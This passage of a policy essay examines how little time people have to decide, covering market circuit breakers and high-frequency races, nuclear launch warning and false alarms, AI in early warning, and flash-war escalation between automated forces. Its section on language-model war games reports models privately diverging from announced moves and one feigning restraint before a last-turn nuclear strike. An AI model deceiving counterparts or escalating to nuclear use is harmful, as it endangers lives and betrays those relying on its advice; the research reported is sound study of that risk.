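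*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect in a mathematical model and then looks for it in trading data. The model has two investors who disagree about how fast company profits will grow. The optimist borrows money to buy extra shares, which is safe only while he can sell quickly if the price drops, so he has to repay his loans before the market shuts. The pessimist must then be willing to hold the shares that the optimist sells. The price at closure therefore depends on the pessimist's valuation alone, whereas without a breaker it would be an average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by their wealth.

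Suppose, with invented figures, that the optimist values a share at $100 and the pessimist at $90. If *w* is the optimist's portion of their total wealth, the normal price is roughly

100*w* + 90(1 − *w*)

and the price at closure is $90. The difference between them is 10*w*. If the two are equally rich, the price is $95 and closure takes $5 off it. If the optimist has nine-tenths of the wealth, the price is $99 and closure takes off $9. The threat of a halt therefore does the most damage when pessimists are few, which is a surprising result. In the full model the price doesn't drop all at once. The optimist sees the threshold approaching and sells gradually, so prices fluctuate more and more as it gets near.

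In an early version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) warn that a regulator who relies on prices from before a circuit breaker existed could badly underestimate how often it will stop trading, and so choose a threshold that is too tight. Falls of 5% might be rare in those prices, but traders then had no halt to fear. Chen advises setting wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile. China had chosen narrower thresholds than the United States, although its shares swing more.

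To isolate the harm a halt can do, Chen, Petukhov and Wang left panic and misinformation, the problems a halt might fix, out of the model in the 2017 version. The market in their model also stays shut once it closes, as China's did at the 7% threshold. The first US threshold triggers only a fifteen-minute halt, which gives investors much less to fear, so the effect should be weaker there.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on E-mini transactions from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a circuit-breaker threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp drops became more likely and trading increased, all as the model predicts. Volatility also rose faster as the threshold got closer. It's hard to tell how much of this the breaker caused, since a market that has just fallen 6% would be volatile even without one.

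Other researchers found evidence against the magnet effect in the halts of March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, instead of rushing to sell as they would under the magnet effect. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group also found no magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% but didn't go on to reach the 7% threshold. On all four halt days it kept falling well past 7%, which suggests that investors wanted lower prices for reasons unrelated to the halt.

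March 2020 was a weak test of the magnet effect, though. On three of the four days, the bad news had arrived overnight and the index crossed 7% within six minutes of opening, so traders had little time to anticipate a halt and trade ahead of it. The market slid towards the threshold during the day only on 18 March, over about two hours. One such day is too little evidence to settle the question, and nobody has yet seen how US traders behave when the market nears 20% and a halt would last until the next day. The evidence fits a magnet effect that is strong when the threshold is tight and the closure long, and weak for a short halt at 7%.

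Halts may also affect prices after trading resumes. Winkelmann (2025) found that prices systematically overshot after halts in E-mini futures. Traders seem to treat the halt itself as news, perhaps because they infer from it that many others are selling.

### Delays too short for people

Suppose a dealer in London offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00. Share futures jump in Chicago, and every fast trader's program calculates that the shares are now worth £10.02. The dealer's program tries to cancel the offer, while other programs send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives first, that buyer makes £20 at the dealer's expense. Economists call this latency arbitrage. The dealer protects itself by charging everyone a little more.

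Ordinary market data don't show these races because they leave out the messages that arrived too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's full record, including failed attempts to buy or cancel, of about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. A typical stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the loser's message had actually arrived first, but random variation in the exchange's computers put it second.

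The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up around a fifth of all trading in these stocks. Six firms won 82% of the races. Profits from races equalled 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside them, or about 53p on a £10,000 trade. Trading immediately cost just over £3 in total on that amount, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut this cost by 17%. They estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, though this extrapolates from nine weeks on a single exchange.

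In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) proposed to remove the prize by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes them together at a single price. They suggested an interval of one second in the draft and a tenth of a second in the published version (2015). In the example, the dealer's cancellation would usually arrive before the interval ended. If it didn't, several buyers would be competing for the same 1,000 shares in the same auction, where a bid of £10.01 would beat a bid of £10.00. They would bid the price up towards £10.02, and the dealer would lose almost nothing.

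Being faster would still help occasionally. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than another can use news that the other can't only if the news breaks in a particular 10 microseconds of each interval. A tenth of a second contains 100,000 microseconds, so this happens about one time in 10,000, and few firms would pay for a faster cable to get an advantage that rare.

IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. Delaying everyone equally doesn't change who arrives first, but IEX doesn't delay its own price updates. Many of its customers use orders whose price automatically follows the best prices on other exchanges. When those prices move, IEX can update the orders before a fast trader reaches them at the old price. A customer who has to send a cancellation isn't protected in this way, because the cancellation goes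 through the same coil.

The delays differ in length by a factor of more than two million:

| Delay | Length | Who or what can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt at 7% or 13% | 15 minutes | Investors, brokers, exchange staff, regulators |
| Single-stock pause | 5 minutes | Traders who follow the stock |
| Countdown before that pause | 15 seconds | Programs, and perhaps an alert trader |
| Batch auction | 0.1 seconds | Programs |
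| IEX's delay | 0.00035 seconds | The exchange's own computers |

Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would stop firms from making the deadline ever shorter, but a tenth of a second is still far too short for people to deliberate. Budish, Cramton and Shim told the US futures regulator that batching would lead dealers to offer more shares at each price, and that this should make small flash crashes less likely. If so, people would have to decide in a hurry less often. An exchange could also hold its auctions once an hour, which would give people time to think, but investors would then have to wait up to an hour to sell.

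### Why exchanges can stop trading

A single regulator, the SEC, can approve a rule that binds every US stock exchange, including those that would rather stay open. No regulator has comparable authority over everyone developing AI, which would make the waiting periods discussed later harder to impose. In May 2026, before overnight trading had begun on the exchanges, they unanimously proposed price limits for it. Under the proposal, published in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), nobody could trade a stock more than about 20% above or below its recent prices, with wider limits for some cheap stocks and funds.

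A halt also has to cover every place where people can trade. If only one exchange stopped, sellers would move to another, and the first exchange would lose business without slowing the fall. In March 2020 the halt covered shares and about 900,000 kinds of option, followed a minute late by futures. The options exchanges then cancelled around 5,000 trades made despite the halt.

Trading firms, exchanges and brokers mostly want halts to work. A trader loses little by waiting fifteen minutes if every rival waits too, and exchanges and brokers earn more when investors trust the prices. Listed companies continue to operate as usual during a halt.

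That common interest doesn't extend to the race for speed. The fastest firms profit from their speed, and exchanges charge them for quicker connections. In 2020 the SEC allowed IEX to protect more kinds of order behind its delay. The trading firm Citadel Securities sued to overturn the decision and lost in 2022. By then, a Citadel Securities executive had also advised the group that endorsed the fifteen-minute halts.

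## Nuclear warning and the minutes left to decide

A long-range missile takes about thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Since the Cold War, US presidents have been able to launch their own land-based missiles before the incoming ones land. To do so, a president would have to learn of the attack, understand it and give an order within those thirty minutes. The US launch system developed around this requirement, according to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017).

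### The thirty-minute budget

Satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile soon after launch. The ones the United States began deploying around 1970 gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from Soviet territory, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The older radars in the far north gave about 15 minutes. Officers then have to judge whether the signal is an attack, which took five minutes in one Cold War alarm and eight in another. If the president decides to launch, the order has to reach the launch crews, and their missiles have to climb clear of the incoming warheads. A 1975 study for the Air Force, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

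The table combines these figures. Its last row is a calculation, since the figures come from different years.

| Minutes | Land-based missile, seen by satellite | Submarine missile, seen by 1960s coastal radar |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before impact | 25 to 30 | 3 to 7 |
| Judging whether it is real | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
| From decision to high altitude | 7 | 7 |
| Left for the president | 10 to 18 | none (5 to 12 short) |

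The time in the last row also has to cover finding the president, connecting the advisers and explaining the options. Published estimates of the time that remains are lower. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best. The two estimates may cover different periods, since Lewis seems to count only from when the president begins to weigh the options.

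Modern satellites can also detect a missile launch from a submarine, and a common estimate of the flight time from near the coast is 10 to 15 minutes. With the same times for judging the warning and launching a response, the president would have at most three minutes to decide and might already be five minutes too late. In 1983, Soviet leaders expected 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack from the United States, but the Pershing II missiles about to arrive in Western Europe could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

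### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and its backup command post. Launch crews for US land-based missiles received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce exactly how. Newspapers mistakenly reported that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer.

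NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that the warning was false. Its staff checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Relations with Moscow were also calm enough for officers to doubt the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, described a false alarm in which a military assistant, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He waited for confirmation, and was one minute from telephoning President Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed these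 calls on the night of the 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The Pentagon blamed the 3 June alarm on a faulty 46-cent chip, which had put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the warning. He couldn't launch anything himself, but his superiors relied on his report, and he told them that the system had malfunctioned. He told the journalist David Hoffman in 1999 that he decided within about five minutes, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which were new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. But missiles would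 still have been below the radars' horizon for some minutes, so the lack of radar detections was weaker evidence than it had been at NORAD. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust. Petrov later told the BBC that he was sure the alarm was false only 23 minutes after the warning, when nothing had landed.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and the rocket looked to them like a missile from a US submarine. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on for what he said was the first time. The analysts Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in 1997 that Russian officers needed about eight minutes to work out that the rocket was heading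 out to sea, only a few minutes before their deadline for a response. Yeltsin therefore had very little time to decide. Some specialists doubt that he came near to ordering a launch, since no dispute between Russia and the United States would have explained an attack by one missile.

Waiting produced the evidence in two of these cases, and it also ended a milder alarm in March 1980. Soviet missiles had actually been launched that time, and one could have landed in an area that included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that officers ended the call after five minutes, once they knew both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Nobody could have learned where the missiles would land much sooner by thinking faster. Petrov had to decide before such evidence arrived, and he relied on his idea of how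 a war would begin.

### Why the deadline binds

Physics sets a missile's flight time, but that time is a deadline only under a policy of launching before impact. A president who planned to retaliate after an attack could wait to see whether any warheads landed.

The policy exists because missile silos can't move. A 1968 history by the US Strategic Air Command argued that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos, and the Carter and Reagan administrations wrote the option into their war plans. Supporters argue that an enemy who can't destroy the missiles on the ground has less reason to attack. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, points out that a president can always wait for more information, but that waiting may sometimes leave the country worse off.

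Suppose *p* is the probability that a warning is real. Let *L* be what the country gains by launching early if it is, and *M* the harm of launching if it isn't. Launching early makes sense only if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*M*, or *p* > *M* / (*L* + *M*)

If the harm of a mistaken nuclear war is 20 times the gain from launching during a real attack, the president should be at least 95% sure that an attack is real before launching. The gain is smaller if submarines could do most of what the silo missiles do. If it is only a hundredth of the harm, the threshold rises to 99%. These ratios are invented, and the gain is very hard to estimate because firing back doesn't save the cities that the first missiles hit. But the ratios show why the survival of other forces matters so much to someone with five minutes to decide.

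False alarms were common enough to make such certainty hard to reach. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven since 1960. NORAD's commander had correctly expressed no confidence in any of them. After the 1980 alarms, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter that more might follow, but was sure that the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that the same errors could have ended worse during a crisis or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

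### How AI could lengthen the window or shorten it

AI can do little to make the first warning earlier, since satellites already detect a launch soon after it happens. It might do much more to shorten the five to eight minutes that officers spent judging whether an attack was real. If it cut that to one minute, the president would gain four to seven minutes to decide, more than doubling the time Lewis estimated.

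*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could help check a warning of nuclear attack. It could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and spot a faulty sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. A system that checked every warning against radar data might have ended the 1979 false alarm in seconds.

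Agahi also warns that an AI that is good at detecting launches may lack the political context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test these systems on missile tests and simulations. The 1979 alarm came from a simulation, and an AI trained on similar ones could have reported with great confidence that an attack was under way.

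Fewer false alarms would also make people more inclined to believe the next warning. Suppose that, in a bad crisis, a real attack is as likely as a false alarm, so a warning has a 50% chance of being real. If AI eliminates nine out of ten false alarms, that chance rises to about 91%, which is still below the 95% threshold in the earlier example. A president who hears that the system is almost never wrong may not notice the shortfall, especially with three minutes left.

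The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could speed up escalation, in which each side answers the other with a more severe move, and overwhelm leaders with information. Both effects would use up time that better sensors had gained. An attacker could also use AI to delay detection, for instance by planning a route around radars or breaking into a warning network.

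AI might also make leaders fear that their forces won't survive. Submarines give a president time because an enemy can't find them all. If AI could pick out their traces in ocean data, or track mobile missile launchers from satellites, leaders would again have more to gain from launching early. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the research organisation RAND argued in 2018 that this effect depends at least as much on what a rival believes AI can do as on what AI can do. A government may therefore feel rushed even by a rival's tracking system that doesn't work. Oceans are large and hard to search, so this danger still looks more distant than that of leaders trusting a warning too much.

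The balance depends on how governments use AI, and so far they seem to have used it sparingly in this area. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work than for nuclear operations. The Pentagon has made some progress on using AI to protect nuclear command systems from hackers.

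### Ways to give leaders more time

Forces that can survive an attack are the most useful way to slow the decision, because a country can rely on them without its enemy's consent. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and that missiles on submarines might survive an attack, so a president could delay the response. Submarines take twelve minutes to fire, compared with two for silos, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. But a submarine at sea doesn't have to fire before the incoming warheads land.

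The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a proposal called "decide under attack," in which the president could order a response during an attack but have the military carry it out later. This would reduce the risk of responding to a false warning and the risk that a president with too little time fails to respond to a real attack. The president would still have to decide under great pressure, and there would need to be a way to cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false.

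The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, could pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker if they had lost contact with the leadership and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. The officers could then fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter, later argued that it made the leadership less likely to act on a false alarm, because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait. Blair was uneasy that the system relied on so few people and so much automation to issue launch orders.

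Governments could also take missiles off alert, so that crews need hours or days to launch them. For example, technicians could pin open a switch in each silo, and a team would have to drive out and remove the pin before the missile could fire. A false alarm would then be over long before anyone could act on it. The US government rejected the idea in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, partly because an enemy might attack before the missiles were ready again. If two countries had both taken their missiles off alert, they might race to restore them in a crisis. That objection is weaker for a country with many submarines at sea, since its rival would gain little by restoring its missiles first.

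Hotlines can help explain an accident. Washington and Moscow set up their first in 1963, after slow messages hampered both sides in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 1976 they agreed on an urgent form of message called NUCFLASH, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The same documents describe a false report in October 1979 of a submarine missile off Oregon, after which Colonel Odom wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". A call to Moscow might have taken most of that time, and an attacker would deny the attack anyway. Advance notice is better if it reaches the people watching the radar.

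### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Scharre and Depp call the statement a valuable first step.

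Congress adopted a similar principle in the US defence act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear decisions. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the section's heading in the law as "Sense of Congress", a label Congress normally uses for opinions rather than enforceable duties.

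In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

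All of these promises concern a *human approval step*, a rule that a person must agree before a system acts. The step is worth having because it prevents a machine from launching on its own because of an error. But a US launch already required the president's approval in 1979, and the president had three to seven minutes to decide. In the formula for the decision window, the promise doesn't change when the missile arrives, when the warning comes or how long a launch takes. It could even put more pressure on the leader if the other side's faster weapons leave less time and the promise prevents the leader from delegating the decision.

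In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams doubts that people have meaningful control if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they must rely on it to keep up. She wants every nuclear-armed state to regularly hold independent reviews of how its systems, including AI, could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Such a safeguard would give a leader more time only if it changed the launch policy, for example by forbidding a nuclear response until someone has confirmed a nuclear explosion. The president would then have hours to decide, but might lose the missiles in the silos.

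## Escalation between automated forces

Some weapons can already fire without a human decision, although a nuclear launch still requires a leader to order it. Since the 1980s, warships have had an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles, which can arrive too fast for a crew to respond. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries that if opposing militaries automate far more than this, their systems could react to each other faster than commanders can follow and turn a minor incident into serious fighting. He calls this a flash war, after the flash crashes in financial markets.

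Scharre argues that an army whose systems react faster has an advantage, so its rival has to speed up too, even if it would rather keep people in control. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if a competitor's machines made worse but faster decisions. Neither side can test its systems against the enemy's real ones in advance, so the two may first interact in a crisis. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre pointed out that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have for such moments. He later told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in an interview that there was no good way to call a timeout in war. He thinks it may be several decades before fighting along a whole front moves too fast for people.

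### One exchange, move by move

In this invented example, two countries, Ardania and Belmark, patrol a disputed strait. Each has given its automated systems rules that its own commanders consider defensive.

| Second | What happens | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A gust carries an Ardanian surveillance drone to within 2 km of a Belmark frigate | None |
| 3 | The frigate shoots the drone down | Destroy any drone within 2 km |
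| 8 | Other Ardanian drones jam the frigate's radar | Blind any ship that fires |
| 14 | A Belmark battery on the shore fires a missile at the ship controlling the drones | Treat jamming as the start of an attack |
| 54 | The missile hits and kills sailors | None |
| 56 | Ardania fires missiles at the battery | Destroy any launcher that hits a crewed ship |

Belmark's commander hears about the drone at second 3 and the battery fires at second 14, so she has eleven seconds to find out why the drone came so close, guess what Ardania's systems will do next and switch the battery to manual control. Her own systems would accept her commands at any point. After a minute, both governments can truthfully say they were responding to an attack.

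The fund's program in the flash crash reacted to its own selling, whereas in the strait each side's defence triggers the other's. CME could pause trading for everyone, but nobody can pause both sides' systems in the strait. If Belmark's commander switches off all her systems, she leaves the frigate undefended against anything already in the air.

Scharre thinks people are better than machines at following ambiguous orders, such as an order to defend themselves without starting a war. An experienced captain might have let the drone drift past. Scharre accepts that AI may also learn to follow such orders, and a good enough system could check the wind and hold its fire. But it would still have only seconds to judge whether Ardania was using the gust as cover.

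### War games with human players

No war has yet begun this way, so much of the evidence comes from games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which players signaled resolve by changing how autonomously their systems operated, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. A player who shows resolve by giving machines more autonomy also has less time to change course. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Because this was a single exploratory game, it is evidence that such escalation can happen, but not of how often it would.

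A later experiment found less cause for concern. *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, whose nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, was threatening one of Green's allies. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group was told how much AI Purple had. Over three rounds, Purple followed a script that escalated from a crisis to large conventional strikes, including attacks on Green's early-warning radars.

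In the second and third rounds, players rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, the risk that their chosen response would lead to nuclear escalation. The two groups didn't differ significantly in these ratings or in the overall severity of their first responses. Most players in both groups combined diplomacy or economic pressure with other measures. After Purple's large strikes, however, players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose a harsher conventional response than those who did.

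This is some evidence against the idea that a rival's AI frightens experienced people into taking nuclear risks. With only 29 players, though, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also had no comparison group whose rival lacked AI. More importantly, people chose every move for Green, and Purple would have escalated whatever Green did, so the games couldn't produce the kind of spiral that Scharre describes. RAND's finding concerned systems that acted at their own speed, so the two results are compatible.

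The CSIS players who knew about Purple's AI discussed attacking the systems that helped its leaders decide, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Other players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI working from old information and giving worse advice. An attack meant to gain time could also look like the start of a larger war.

### Crises played by language models

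Researchers have also had language models play the leaders. In an early example, Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran war games among invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against each other in pairs in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level choices carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made the action more severe, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

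Nine games had no explicit deadline, and the other twelve had a time limit counted in turns. The table leaves out games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly held back while its opponents took territory in games without a deadline, but it used tactical nuclear weapons (those aimed at forces in the disputed area) in every game that had one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 125 is a nuclear signal such as an alert and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. In one game, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, just before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional move.

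These deadlines signaled to a losing model that it would soon have no further chance to recover. Payne changed only the binding deadline, not the deliberation time, and the models' choices still became far more extreme. A leader who fears that an attack will destroy the country's missiles in their silos faces a similar incentive, even with plenty of time to think.

The result is tentative. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as fear of a first strike, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. There were also only twelve games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times the accident rule had escalated a less severe choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

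The rules also rewarded escalation, since territory generally went to the side that chose the more severe action. That may help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

A model's answer can also change when the crisis stays the same. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of questions. The proportion of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23% across models. Adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible raised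 this proportion for three of the eight. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same nine rounds of escalation and had them choose the tenth move, changing only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Games like these can reveal unforeseen ways for a crisis to go wrong and show which details change the outcome. They can't be used to estimate how likely a flash war is, because the designers decide which moves exist and what counts as winning, and no player's life is at risk. A model launching missiles in a game also isn't evidence that an air-defence system would, because armies don't use chatbots to run air defences. The games are closer to the work of an AI that advises a commander, and for that use the inconsistency is worrying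 in itself.

### Where deciding is the slowest step

Faster decisions speed up a fight significantly only if deciding took up much of the time. A missile takes half an hour to cross an ocean however quickly a computer orders the launch, and troops, fuel and ammunition take even longer to move. The invented figures below show how much faster one side's move becomes when a one-second automatic decision replaces a five-minute human one.

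| Move | Time apart from deciding | Total with a person | Total when automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile across an ocean | 30 min | 35 min | 30 min |
| Missile across a strait | 1 min | 6 min | 1 min |
| Command to software already inside an enemy network | 1 sec | 5 min | 2 sec |

Automation makes little difference in the first row, but in the third it makes the move about 150 times faster, so the flash-war argument looks strongest for cyber operations. Breaking into a network can take months of preparation, but an attacker who is already inside can do damage almost at once. A program that automatically strikes back might also hit a hospital whose computers the attacker had taken over. But the damage from many cyberattacks can be repaired, and a government that has lost some computers can usually take days to decide whether to use force. The danger is greater if an automated exchange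 spreads into the networks that control nuclear weapons. The country whose networks were affected might mistake this for preparation for a first strike, and its leaders would then have only minutes to decide how to respond.

Drones at short range also leave people little time to decide, since one flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine's front lines had tens of thousands of drones, but that people controlled most of them remotely and the drones didn't work together. Jamming gives armies a reason to make drones more autonomous, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot must either act alone or fail. A fast exchange between such drones would probably end when those within range were gone. It could still start a war along a quiet border, though it might not change much between armies already fighting.

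A warship needs about ten hours to sail 300 nautical miles at 30 knots, which gives governments time to decide whether to send it. Once it is within 12 km of an enemy launcher, it may have 40 seconds to react. Harvard's Belfer Center judged that the United States was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and the difficulty of understanding advanced AI. But uncrewed boats could cause trouble without firing. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that using them to deceive an enemy could be destabilising in a place as crowded with military forces as the South China Sea.

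A flash war is therefore most plausible between forces that are already near each other or inside each other's networks. Distance gives people more time to decide. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 40 seconds to travel 12 km and about five and a half minutes to travel 100 km.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay doubts that war will suit automation at all, and suggests that predictions of war at machine speed keep failing to come true. Commercial AI does well where there are plenty of data, many chances to practise and stable institutions, whereas war is rare, confusing and lawless, and each side tries to mislead the other. Lindsay gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against Soviet missiles. Its supporters argued that the task had to be automated because it required such speed, but that didn't make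 it feasible.

AI has improved greatly since Lindsay wrote, when ChatGPT was still new. But even a much better model has few real wars to learn from, and an enemy will still hide what it is doing. If commanders share his doubts, they will automate less, making flash wars less likely. However, the systems in the strait followed rules that a programmer could have written decades ago. A flash war needs fast systems that commanders trust, whether or not those systems understand what is happening. Poor information could make a flash war more likely, because it makes a system more likely to mistake a gust of wind for an attack.

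### When a person has to approve each move

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, the army officer Kyle Brown and two academics argue that a human approval step, meant as a safeguard, may only delay escalation unless something stops every side. They add that it could even make an unstable situation worse by adding complexity and uncertainty. They don't work through a case in detail, but the strait is an example.

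Suppose Belmark's battery can't fire until an officer approves, which takes three minutes. In the exchange above, Ardania's systems act only in response to Belmark's actions. At second 14 the battery doesn't fire, so no ship is hit and Ardania has no reason to fire. The officer finds that the frigate's radar is jammed and a drone is missing, and has time to telephone someone. Belmark's approval step has stopped the escalation even though Ardania doesn't have one.

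Now suppose the jamming was the start of a real attack, and Ardania will destroy the battery at second 90 whatever Belmark does. The officer is still reading the report when the missiles land. Waiting for approval has delayed Belmark's response but not the fighting. Belmark's leaders may then order a larger strike than the battery would have made, because they have fewer weapons left and expect the next decision to come too late as well.

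Brown and his co-authors are therefore right only if the enemy is advancing rather than just reacting. At second 14, the officer can't tell which Ardania is doing.

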